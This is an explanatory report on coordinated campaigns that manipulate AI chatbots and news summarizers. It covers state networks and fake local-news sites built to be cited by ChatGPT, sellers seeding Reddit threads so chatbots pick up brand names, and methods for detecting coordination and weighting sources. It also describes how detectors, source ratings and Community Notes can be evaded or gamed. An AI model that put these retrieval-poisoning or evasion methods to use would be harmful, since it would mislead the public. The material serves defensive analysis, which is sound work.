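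GDI also ran the nearest thing to a proper comparison in any of these cases. It blocked 191 state-linked sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the question may have suggested the answer. With 34 answers, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but it shows that changing a model's search results doesn't necessarily change its answers.

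### What the NPR test can tell us about manipulation

In the August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. The testers asked two questions about each story, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened correctly, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR called answers that did only some of this "muddled" and counted them as failures.

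When NPR compared the AI tools with ordinary search on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, it counted only responses that did not challenge the false story at all as failures. A page of links failed if every relevant result repeated the story uncritically. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than plain links, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

The standard favors plain links, because a page with nine false articles and one accurate one would pass, even though a reader might click only on the first. The summaries may therefore compare a little better with plain links in practice than they did in the test. The companies' summaries are also hard to compare with each other, because they didn't cover the same questions. Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half.

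Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection weakens the debunking rate somewhat, since NPR counted muddled answers as failures, but it weakens the comparison with plain links much less, since that comparison excluded muddled answers. The second objection is fair for estimating how often people see false answers, but it is less relevant to an operator preparing for an attack, because data voids occur with rare questions.

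The test is limited as evidence of manipulation because all 15 stories came from governments or their allies, with no comparison group of false stories that nobody was pushing. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search did. Claude's answers were more likely to include such sources when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. These sources may have caused the failures, but the same pattern would appear if some stories had few good sources.

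Another NewsGuard audit from that month, Lin and Blachez's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (2026), found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to answer questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the reader uninformed but doesn't spread the falsehood, so a failure rate that includes refusals is a poor measure of how easily someone could steer a chatbot. Refusals can also hide a weakness. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that false answers in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18% to 35% in a year as chatbots stopped declining to answer.

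### Two cases that didn't need a fake crowd

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community with roughly 830,000 members, stopped accepting standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved those topics into weekly threads, TechSpot reported. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators said companies selling these products were covertly posting there so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts.

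The sellers seem to have used real popularity instead of faking it. Shopifreaks' *Brands are spamming Reddit’s r/biohackers* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the story, describes marketing agencies slipping brand names into already busy threads through old, human-looking accounts and real people they paid. The complaint was about posts rather than votes, though fake upvotes might have moved those comments higher.

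The moderators' suspicion is believable because they know their community well. But they also described a surge of interest in peptides, and an enthusiastic customer can write much the same post as a paid promoter. The complaint, as reported, included no measurement of whether chatbots' answers changed, though the Cornell Tech experiments with planted text make such an effect plausible. An auditor could test for it by asking chatbots about the brands with and without the suspect comments.

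Much more evidence exists about a set of websites that posed as local news before the US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarizes an NPR investigation from 30 October. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, had identified 37 related sites, mostly promoting Democrats. Their operator set them all up on 15 September and registered all but one within eight minutes. Nobody has identified the operator, but the timing is hard to explain without coordination.

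NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions on 22 and 23 October, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. The sites were then about five weeks old. They openly allowed AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and many of their articles were written as questions and answers. Every site had a plain-text list of its articles for language models to read. None of this involves likes, shares or visitors, so the operator, like the Pravda network's, could reach a chatbot without first finding an audience.

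In one answer, ChatGPT ranked the Democrat Sean McCann first among candidates in a Michigan district who cared about affordability, saying he had the "most detailed published affordability plan". It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, one of the network's sites, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. When NPR later repeated a query five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but praised the plan in only some of the answers. McCann may also really have had the most detailed plan, and NPR could not test what ChatGPT would have written without the Beacon in its search.

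Google's Gemini cited none of the sites, although it declined to answer seven times, and AI Overviews didn't mention them either. At least one site had reached Google's first page of results in early October, ranking above Ballotpedia, an established guide to US elections. Google said it had found a policy violation and acted on it. That may be why the sites didn't appear in its AI products' answers, but NPR didn't test those products before Google acted.

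### Grades for each case

In the table, "established" means that there are published records, such as registration data or citations, that support the answer directly.

| Case | Coordination | Effect on retrieval | Effect on the summary or answer | Could ordinary error explain it? | Fake engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv headline, 2024 | Possible; identical posts, but no account data | Likely; X displayed the false posts with the story | Likely; the headline matches the false posts | Partly; individuals may have copied a profitable rumour | Possible through mass posting; no evidence of fake likes |
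| Grok in the 2025 conflict | Not shown | Not shown for coordinated posts; a community note had a clear effect | Not shown for coordinated posts | Yes, for most of the errors | Not shown |
| Grok in the 2026 war | 31 accounts under one man's control, according to X | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, including rejections of true footage | Unknown |
| Pravda network | Established | Established for narrow questions | Plausible in data voids, but not isolated | Often; few other sources covered the claims | Not needed; tiny audience |
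| Stories in the NPR and NewsGuard test | State-linked actors spread all 15 | Chatbots cited state-aligned sites about as often as search did | Unproved; no comparison with stories nobody pushed | Yes, for an unknown share | Not tested |
| r/biohackers, 2026 | Alleged by moderators | Unknown | Unknown | Genuine interest could explain some of the posts | Not needed; sellers reportedly used busy threads |
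| Imitation local-news sites, 2026 | Established; operator unknown | Established for ChatGPT | Likely in some answers, but not isolated | Not the repeated citations; possibly the praise | Not needed |

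## Detecting coordination before a summary is published

Investigators usually establish coordination weeks or months after the event, but the operator of a news summarizer has only minutes to judge whether a burst of posts comes from many people or a few. Ten minutes into the dam rumour, most of the 400 accounts will have posted about it only once. One post reveals little about who wrote it, so the operator has to compare the accounts and look at what they did before the rumour began.

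### Linking accounts by what they do

The standard method comes from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that authentic users act fairly independently, so a surprising lack of independence suggests coordination. The method needs no examples of past campaigns:

1. Choose a behaviour that independent people would seldom share, such as posting the same links, the same text or at the same times. Leave out accounts that have done too little to compare.
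2. Link each account to the items it posted.
3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is, giving popular items less weight.
4. Keep only the strongest ties, typically the top 0.5% or 1%.
5. Find the clusters of accounts that these ties connect, and read what they posted.

For the third step, researchers often use cosine similarity. Each account becomes a list of weights, one for each link it posted. A common weight is ln(1 + N / n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that posted the link. The similarity of accounts A and B is then:

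cosine = Σ (A's weight × B's weight) / (length of A × length of B)

The sum runs over all the links, and an account's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose the data covers 100,000 accounts. A and B belong to the dam campaign, and C is a frightened resident who shared the same video:

| Link | Accounts that posted it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the "cracked" dam | 400 | 5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
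| Betting site | 500 | 5.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice of a school closure | 1,000 | 4.6 | No | No | Yes |
| National weather warning | 20,000 | 1.8 | Yes | No | Yes |

A and B have a similarity of (5.5² + 5.3²) / (7.85 × 7.64) = 0.97. For A and C, it is (5.5² + 1.8²) / (7.85 × 7.39) = 0.58. If every link had counted equally, the figures would have been 0.82 and 0.67, a much narrower gap. All three accounts shared the video, so the link to the betting site, which has nothing to do with the dam, distinguishes the campaign from the resident.

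The weights should come from a broad sample of the platform. If N had included only the 1,000 accounts discussing the dam, the video's weight would have dropped from 5.5 to about 1.3, because the campaign's own posts would have made the video look popular.

A real system would need more than four links. Pacheco and colleagues required at least ten retweets per account when they compared retweets, and eight posts when they compared timing. Few accounts will reach those numbers in the first minutes of a rumour. A practical system would build the network in advance from several weeks of saved posts, update it every night, and look up the accounts when a burst begins. This should work well against operators like those in Turkey, who used the same accounts for unrelated trends, but accounts that an operator had kept dormant until then would have no history to compare.

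### Thresholds and time windows

Flagging every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a fixed number, such as 0.7, is misleading because very active accounts can be that similar by chance. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) shuffled which accounts had used which items, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance. In data that included a Cuban campaign, the typical chance similarity of two accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each had used 500, counting repeats. Two pairs in the data both had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a figure that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair.

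Silva and colleagues therefore replace each similarity with the probability of reaching it by chance, and combine these probabilities across retweets, hashtags and links. They tested the method on nine past campaigns and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. Their best version averaged about 0.75, but it ranged from 1.0 on a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 on an Iranian one, where ordinary accounts looked more suspicious than the campaign's. These scores exclude about half of the campaign accounts, which had done too little to be compared. In one Chinese campaign, only 124 of 699 accounts remained.

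The operator must also decide how close together in time two actions have to be to count as coordinated. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) lists existing detectors with windows of 10 seconds, 30 seconds, 60 seconds, 5 minutes and 7 days. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) compared windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 known campaigns. Short windows caught tightly synchronized accounts but missed slower coordination, while long ones also connected people who had independently shared something popular. Overlapping the windows made little difference, so an operator can skip the extra computation it requires and run a short window and a long one side by side.

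### Why bot scores aren't enough

A bot detector examines accounts one at a time and estimates whether software runs each of them. This is fast and sometimes works very well. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) analysed 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. People ran these accounts, so finding them was mostly troll detection rather than bot detection, but the researchers also judged each account separately. Using only an account's first three actions, they reached an F1 of 91.4%, a score that is high only when a detector finds most of the target accounts and flags few others. The Russian accounts often began by starting several threads in quick succession, whereas ordinary newcomers tended to reply to other people.

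That result comes from a single campaign that ran from 2015 to 2018. The researchers trained and tested their classifier on accounts from the same group, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise a different operator. Published accuracy figures for detecting bots run by language models also vary widely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites detection rates above 98% in controlled tests, but also a study in which up to 29.6% of such bots escaped detection.

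Even an accurate bot detector can miss coordinated accounts, because it measures automation. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of their case studies, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

Hijacked accounts are especially hard for a bot detector to catch because they have real owners and histories. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) investigated complaints about a family of web games called RoundYearFun. They connected a test account on X to one of the games. Without notice, the game's app made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts.

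Volunteers are even harder to detect, because their accounts show nothing wrong when examined one by one. The BJP's campaigns in 2019 were detectable only because participants posted the same text and started at the same time.

The wording of a post no longer helps much either. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained a detector that recognised GPT-4o's tweets with 99.9% accuracy. After they trained GPT-4o further on real tweets, accuracy fell to 71.6%, even though the detector had learned from examples of the new output. Ready-made detectors never exceeded 61% on text from models trained this way, and people scored 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o is now an old model, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be easier to detect.

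A single account's behaviour can be just as uninformative. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated AI bots with 1,140 people and found that the two groups' patterns of action changed over time to a similar degree. According to *TRACE-Bot* (2026), bots run by language models have notably reduced the performance of the best conventional detectors. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that individual AI messages appear organic and that coordinated influence shows up only in the aggregate. A bot score is still useful as one piece of evidence, but a low score shouldn't clear an account.

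### Tests on new campaigns and AI-written ones

An operator needs to know how a detector performs on a campaign it has never seen. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested this with 20 Twitter campaigns. Common detectors had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.92 when trained and tested on the same state's campaigns, but their scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.55, close to guessing, when tested on another state's campaigns.

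Training on more campaigns helped only somewhat. A detector trained on twelve campaigns scored 0.62 on operators absent from its training data. Tian and Rizoiu then raised the score to 0.81 by training a detector against simulated accounts that adapted to it and posted text written by a language model. Without such training, two methods that compare accounts scored 0.70 and 0.79, while the four methods that judge accounts separately scored between 0.44 and 0.65. This is good evidence for comparing accounts, although all the real campaigns date from before March 2021.

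In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted fictional campaigns written by a language model into real data from up to 195 public Telegram channels. Because they knew which channels were fake, they could measure errors exactly. They tested detectors for identical text, shared links and synchronized timing. Each detector found the campaigns that had the pattern it was designed to detect, but did little better than chance on the others.

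A fourth detector compared the meaning of posts, so it could match a sentence with its paraphrase or translation. It found every campaign in which each fake channel posted its story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When the fake channels posted a vague story once a day, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious was fake.

For trending news, this is fairly encouraging. A group that wants to create a trend in minutes has to post a lot at once, which it can't do quietly. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis gave their detectors two weeks of posts. They didn't test what a detector can find in the first ten minutes, when a summarizer would need the result.

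False alarms varied by campaign and community. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the fake channels, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels in the louder campaigns. In one of the quiet campaigns, it wrongly flagged 16.6%, including 30% of channels promoting alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. By contrast, a detector based on shared words wrongly flagged five of only eight Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. Operators should therefore check false alarms separately for each community, because a low average can hide frequent false alarms for one side.

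Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where a language model wrote nearly everything except official and state-media posts. All the detectors failed there, because the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones do. Channels on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with AI. The campaigns persuaded some of the simulated ordinary channels to repeat their stories, and the detectors then flagged many of those channels as part of the campaign.

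*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. If so, methods that look for those patterns should keep some of their value against campaigns run by AI agents.

### Why most alarms are wrong

Suppose a platform has 10,000 bursts of activity a day and 2% of them, or 200, are manipulated. A detector catches 90% of the manipulated bursts and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 genuine ones. It raises 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only about 27% of its alarms are correct.

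The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of bursts that are manipulated, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine bursts that it wrongly flags. The table keeps p at 2% and changes the detector:

| Detector | Alarms a day | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 670 | 180 | 27% |
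| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 690 | 200 | 29% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 229 | 180 | 79% |
| Catches 85%, wrongly flags 10% | 1,150 | 170 | 15% |

Catching every manipulated burst would barely reduce the share of flags that are wrong, because the false alarms come from the 9,800 genuine bursts. Flagging fewer genuine bursts helps far more. The last row uses the error rates of Tian and Rizoiu's best detector against their simulated accounts. Those rates apply to accounts rather than bursts, so the row only illustrates how six out of seven flags can be wrong even when a detector has a respectable F1. Researchers often test on equal numbers of fake and real accounts, which hides the problem.

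The 2% is invented, and the true figure varies by place. About a fifth of Turkey's daily top five trends were fake in 2020. If p were 20%, the same detector's alarms would be correct 82% of the time. An operator can estimate its own p by having people investigate a random sample of bursts, including ones the detector didn't flag.

A second detector could help too. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 87% of the bursts that both flagged would be manipulated. In practice the errors won't be independent, because news of a real crack in the dam would set off both a timing detector and a wording detector.

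Automatic blocking makes little sense at these error rates. The first detector in the table would suppress 490 genuine stories a day to stop 180 manipulated ones. That would be worthwhile only if publishing a manipulated story did at least 2.7 times as much harm as suppressing a genuine one. For celebrity gossip, either mistake does little harm. For warnings about a dam, suppressing a true one could kill people, and so could publishing a false one that sends thousands of drivers onto the same road.

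Reviewing 670 alarms a day by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 112 hours, or 14 people on eight-hour shifts. A sensible compromise is to reduce the influence of engagement automatically whenever the detector raises an alarm and to send only the most consequential stories to a person. If the dam has really cracked, a report from the fire brigade can still get into the summary when engagement counts for less. An alarm is evidence of coordinated posting and doesn't tell the reviewer whether the claim is true.

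### Crowds that organise honestly

Many false alarms come from people who are coordinating legitimately. Panayiotou and colleagues point out that protests, support for public causes and the spread of emergency information can all produce the same patterns as manipulation. Pacheco and colleagues note that share buttons on news sites can also cause false alarms, because they generate identical messages for everyone who uses them.

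One of their findings shows how difficult the classification can be. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, their largest cluster contained 404 accounts that had posted the same sequences of hashtags. All of them used an app called Backfire Trump, which posted messages to Donald Trump calling for stricter gun laws whenever someone died from gun violence. The posts were automated and coordinated, and some of their claims didn't match the records of the Gun Violence Archive, but the people who let the app post for them were still expressing their own political views.

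The usual solution, as with the nurses' union, is to judge coordinated posting by whether it deceives people, not by how many take part. Ten thousand real fans who agree to post about a singer at noon aren't deceiving anyone, but forty fake residents describing a crack in a dam are. This is fair to large movements and doesn't require the operator to take sides.

Outsiders often can't tell who is behind an account, which weakens this approach. Protesters in a dictatorship may use false names and plan in private to avoid the police, which can make them look just like a covert campaign. Sincere people can also serve someone else's deception. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes how activists may become "unwitting agents" of a state operation when they spread its stories. Those activists are honest about who they are, so a test for fake identities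 wouldn't flag them.

Fortunately, a summarizer has an easier decision to make than a platform does. A platform that suspends an account is accusing someone, so it needs evidence of deception. A summarizer only has to decide how many independent witnesses it has. It can treat 400 copies of a sentence about the dam as one report without deciding whether the people who posted them were lying. The same approach works in the hard cases:

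- **Fan campaigns.** The posts show that fans are organised, not that the wider public shares their enthusiasm.
- **Protests.** A thousand people using one slogan may be a thousand real supporters. For a factual claim that they all copied from the organisers, such as the size of the crowd, the organisers are the only source.
- **Emergency appeals.** If hundreds of people paste the fire brigade's warning, the system should go to the original and rely on the fire brigade. The copies add little, but they are no reason to distrust the warning.
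- **Brigades of sincere people.** Hundreds of newcomers who vote down a correction may mean it, but the operator can compare the vote with how the thread stood before they arrived.

When a story is about opinion, the right test is whether the accounts belong to the people whose opinion is reported, not whether they are independent. Before a summary says that residents are angry with the water company, the operator needs to know whether the angry accounts belong to residents. If the operator can't find out, it has no good basis for publishing a claim about what residents think.

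### What an outsider can't see

A platform that summarizes its own posts can check which accounts voted together and whether they used the same devices. Most other summarizers have only public posts, comments and timestamps. Schneider and colleagues describe these as the main material left for detection as platforms restrict access to other data.

| Evidence | What an outsider usually gets | Partial substitute |
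|---|---|---|
| Text, links and times of public posts | Available, sometimes at a high price | Not needed |
| Deleted posts | Nothing after deletion | Save posts as they appear |
| Votes and likes by account | Totals only | Record the totals every minute and look for jumps without matching replies or views |
| Devices and network addresses | Nothing | None |
| App used to post | No longer available from X | None |

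Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected the number of views, forwards, replies and reactions for each Telegram message they studied, but they did so more than a year after the messages appeared, so the totals didn't show when the engagement had arrived. An operator that records the same totals every minute would see a sudden jump, but not who caused it.

Losing the app field makes detection less accurate. When Pote and colleagues ranked accounts from 26 past Twitter campaigns, the median AUC was 0.64 with the field and 0.56 without it, so by this method the remaining signals are only slightly better than guessing. They also report that access to X's data has become extremely expensive for researchers and that the company no longer provides Twitter's archives of removed accounts, which most of these studies depend on. Developers will therefore keep training new detectors on old campaigns.

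The law does little to help commercial summarizers get platform data. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and gives other qualifying researchers access to public data. Both groups must be independent of commercial interests and use the data to study systemic risks, so a company that sells news summaries wouldn't normally qualify. It could work with a university team that does, but the findings would arrive long after the story.

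The company's remaining option is to negotiate for more information in its contract with the platform. The platform probably won't share raw device data for privacy reasons, but it could supply results computed from that data, such as the number of separate people or groups it believes are behind a burst, the share of likes from accounts it distrusts, and an alert when many posts on one topic disappear at once. The company should also check whether the contract requires it to erase its copies of posts that users delete. If so, it should ask to keep at least a count of those posts and their posting times, because a trend built on deleted posts may leave no other evidence.

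## Weighting sources and discounting engagement

An operator can make all crowds count for less in its ranking, even if it can't tell which are fake. This also reduces the influence of honest crowds, and each way of doing it hurts different people.

### Ignoring likes or capping them

The bluntest remedy is to remove engagement from both the ranking and the text that the model reads. This makes fake likes useless, but it also discards the real ones that give the summarizer early warning of emergencies. It doesn't stop 400 accounts from crowding the search results with posts about the dam. An operator that buys its results from a search service also can't remove the likes that the service has already counted.

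Capping likes or taking their logarithm keeps part of the engagement signal. Suppose a post repeating the rumour has 400 likes and the water company's denial has 12, an advantage of 33 to 1. If the ranking counts no more than 50 likes per post, the advantage shrinks to about 4 to 1. If it instead scores each post as log2(1 + likes), the scores are 8.6 and 3.7, or a little over 2 to 1. Both methods limit the damage, but the rumour stays ahead of the denial.

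The unit a cap applies to matters more than the cap's size. If each of the 400 accounts posted once about the dam and liked all the others' posts, they would produce 159,600 likes. A cap of 50 likes per post would still let through 20,000. Counting each account once per story, however much it posts or likes, would reduce the total to 400. An operator that sees only totals can't do this, but it can set a single cap for all posts that make the same claim.

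An operator can still use likes to decide what to look into. A sudden rise in likes is a good reason to search for official statements about the dam, but it is weak evidence that the dam has cracked.

### Counting clusters instead of accounts

Even at one count per account, 400 fake accounts would outnumber most honest sources in the first half hour. A stricter method counts independent clusters, treating accounts that the operator has linked through shared behaviour as one. The operator can then combine the number of clusters with a rating of the source:

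weight = reliability × log2(1 + independent clusters)

Reliability ranges from 0 to 1, and the clusters are separate groups of accounts that support or share an item. The formula and the numbers in the table are illustrative, and an operator would have to fit both to its own past stories.

| Item | Reliability | Independent clusters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Official denial | 0.9 | 50 | 5.1 |
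| Local paper | 0.7 | 22 | 3.2 |
| Eyewitness | 0.4 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Rumour, if the attackers pass as 40 clusters | 0.2 | 40 | 1.07 |

With its accounts grouped into one cluster, the rumour scores far below the denial. If the system had multiplied reliability by the number of accounts, the rumour would have scored 0.2 × 400 = 80, and the denial, with one account per cluster, would have scored 45. The logarithm alone would reduce the rumour's score to 1.7, even if the system counted all 400 accounts separately, and clustering lowers it further to 0.2.

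If the attackers pass as 40 clusters, the rumour rises to 1.07, just above the eyewitness. It would need about 58,000 clusters to match the local paper and about 48 million to match the denial. Attackers can't realistically outweigh a well-rated source that many people have shared just by adding clusters.

A new denial has no such protection. Five minutes after the water company posts it, perhaps one cluster has shared it, so its weight is 0.9 × log2(2) = 0.9, and 22 clusters sharing the rumour are enough to outweigh it. A fixed minimum weight for sources with direct knowledge would help. It would also make more sense, because the 50 groups that share the denial haven't inspected the dam, so their shares show only that people noticed it. If the local paper's article only repeats the company's statement, the paper isn't an independent source either.

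Clustering can also merge people who are independent. If five unconnected households paste the same evacuation notice above their own photos, a crude detector might treat them as one cluster, which would cut the eyewitness weight from 1.0 to 0.4.

### Who gets a good rating

Raising the rumour's reliability rating from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles its weight, whereas doubling its clusters from 40 to 80 adds less than 0.2 to the weight. Reliability ratings therefore need more protection than cluster counts. Attackers can get a good rating by hijacking an account that already has one, or by imitating a kind of source that usually deserves one, as the fake local-news sites did before the US midterms. A rating should lapse when an account suddenly changes its name, subject or owner.

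An operator could set ratings by checking a sample of each source's past claims:

reliability = (2 + correct claims) / (10 + checked claims)

The formula adds 2 to a source's correct claims and 10 to its checked claims, then divides the first total by the second. Both numbers are arbitrary, and they give a source with no record a rating of 0.2. A national newspaper with 950 correct claims out of 1,000 gets 0.94, while a village news site that got all ten of its checked claims right gets only 0.6 because so few have been checked. A higher starting rating would help the village site, but it would also help every new fake site. Witnesses fare worst, since the person who first sees water coming through the wall has probably never posted news before.

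Ratings can do the most harm where the government controls the media. Suppose the dam has cracked, and the government owns both the water company and the local paper. The table then gives 5.1 to the company's false denial, 3.2 to the paper that repeats it, and 1.0 to the truthful eyewitness. Treating the company and the paper as one source would remove the false appearance of confirmation, but the denial alone would still outweigh the eyewitness about five to one. In such a country, an operator should give officials lower ratings on subjects where they have something to hide, and needs local knowledge to identify those subjects.

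Sources will also dispute their ratings, especially if they suspect a political motive. The operator can give them fewer grounds for dispute by rating factual errors instead of slant, publishing its criteria, and hearing appeals. Broad bands are easier to defend than exact scores, because the evidence might justify placing a newspaper in the top third but will hardly justify scoring it 0.7 instead of 0.65.

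### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, does without ratings of outlets. Other users rate each note, but X doesn't simply count the votes. It looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the model at the centre of the system:

rating = μ + user intercept + note intercept + user factor × note factor

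A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and μ is the general level of all ratings. The user intercept measures how generous a rater is, and the note intercept measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms. The two factors place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which typically corresponds to political orientation. Their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. Software estimates these values from past ratings, and X shows a note only if its intercept reaches about 0.40 and it passes several other checks.

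Suppose 20 raters with a factor of +0.5 all call a note helpful, and 20 with a factor of −0.5 all call it unhelpful. Let μ be 0.2 and every user intercept 0. Ignoring the real system's adjustments, finding the note's values is like drawing a straight line through the ratings, from 0 (unhelpful) at a factor of −0.5 to 1 (helpful) at +0.5. The slope, 1, is the note factor. The line's height at a factor of 0 is 0.5, and subtracting μ leaves a note intercept of 0.3, which is too low.

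If a brigade of 400 more raters joins the +0.5 side and calls the note helpful, the share of helpful ratings rises from 50% to 95%. But the line already passed through 1 at +0.5, so it doesn't move, and the note intercept stays at 0.3. If the 20 opponents had also found the note helpful, the line would have been flat at 1 and the intercept would have been 0.8.

A platform could rank posts in the same way, giving more credit for likes that come from both sides. Outsiders can't, because they don't know who liked what, but they can use the notes that X publishes. Even with better data, the method would be limited, because people on both sides can agree on something false. A rumour about a dam, for example, may not divide them along the usual political lines, in which case agreement across those lines would be very weak evidence that the rumour is true.

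### How the agreement test fails

The model infers viewpoints from rating histories, so a group whose accounts appear to hold opposing views can fake agreement. In a simulation with X's data, Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. They tested only the central model. X also recalculates scores without its most active 0.1% of raters, requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, and looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes.

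As part of this research, X added a check that uses only the ratings it requested from contributors. If a note's score from those ratings differs too much from its overall score, X doesn't show the note. Attackers can't count on X asking their accounts about the note they want to promote. The researchers estimate that if X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, attackers would need 100 times as many accounts. That estimate comes from a simple cost model, not from real attacks, and four of the researchers work on Community Notes.

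Attackers may instead want to keep a good note hidden. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. Even when every rater was honest, more than 40% of the helpful notes stayed unpublished. When about 12% of raters, acting without coordination, consistently marked down notes they recognised as helpful, no helpful notes were published. X's code removes raters who often disagree with the final result, but in this case the bad raters were determining that result. Real raters may behave differently, but the simulation suggests that far less than a majority of raters can keep a correction hidden.

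Many notes fail simply because too few people rate them. According to Truong and colleagues, X had published only 8.3% of notes by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows why good notes wait. The system shrinks the scores of notes with few ratings, which raises the support they need:

support needed per rating = 0.40 × (1 + 8.97 / number of ratings)

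Support here means how much better people rate the note than their generosity and viewpoints would predict. With 200 ratings, a note needs average support of 0.42, but with 10 ratings it needs 0.76. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that met the model's other conditions and would also have met the support requirement if similar ratings had kept arriving. But among those notes that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

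Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong as that behind five notes X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side, and it caps the weight of any one rater. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 that X hadn't published. For notes that both systems published, it was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Under this rule, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7%, up from 4.0%. An operator that worries more about attackers suppressing notes than promoting them might accept that trade-off. Even the faster system would probably be too slow for the dam rumour.

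The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) describes where this kind of agreement is a poor guide. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advises the company not to introduce its version of the system in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, where delays are dangerous and armed groups or governments may manipulate the ratings. It also recommends initially leaving out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and those with repressive governments and weak civil societies. Contributors need independent media to support their notes, so captured media weaken this method as well as source ratings. Where politics, religion, language and caste divide people in different ways, agreement within the majority can look like agreement across society on a single scale, so a note that misleads people about a minority could pass.

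### Scoring sources by how well they predict one another

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a method that needs no human raters. It scores each source by how well its claims predict those of the others and leaves low scorers out of the summary. This should give people who write web pages a reason to be accurate, because accurate pages would get more exposure. The method has five steps:

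1. Split the sources at random into two groups.
2. Have a language model summarize each group and break the summary into separate claims.
3. Check whether each source supports, contradicts or ignores the claims from the other group, so that no source can influence the claims used to judge it.
4. Score each source by comparing its answers with those of other sources.
5. Remove sources below a set score and write the summary from the rest.

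For each pair of sources, the score is:

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims

The subtraction removes agreement that is unrelated to the facts. Suppose two careful sources agree on 90% of claims. If one source's answer about one claim matches the other's answer about a different claim half the time, by chance, the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Two sources that contradict every claim would do well under a majority vote because they agree 100% of the time, but their answers about different claims also always match, so they score zero here.

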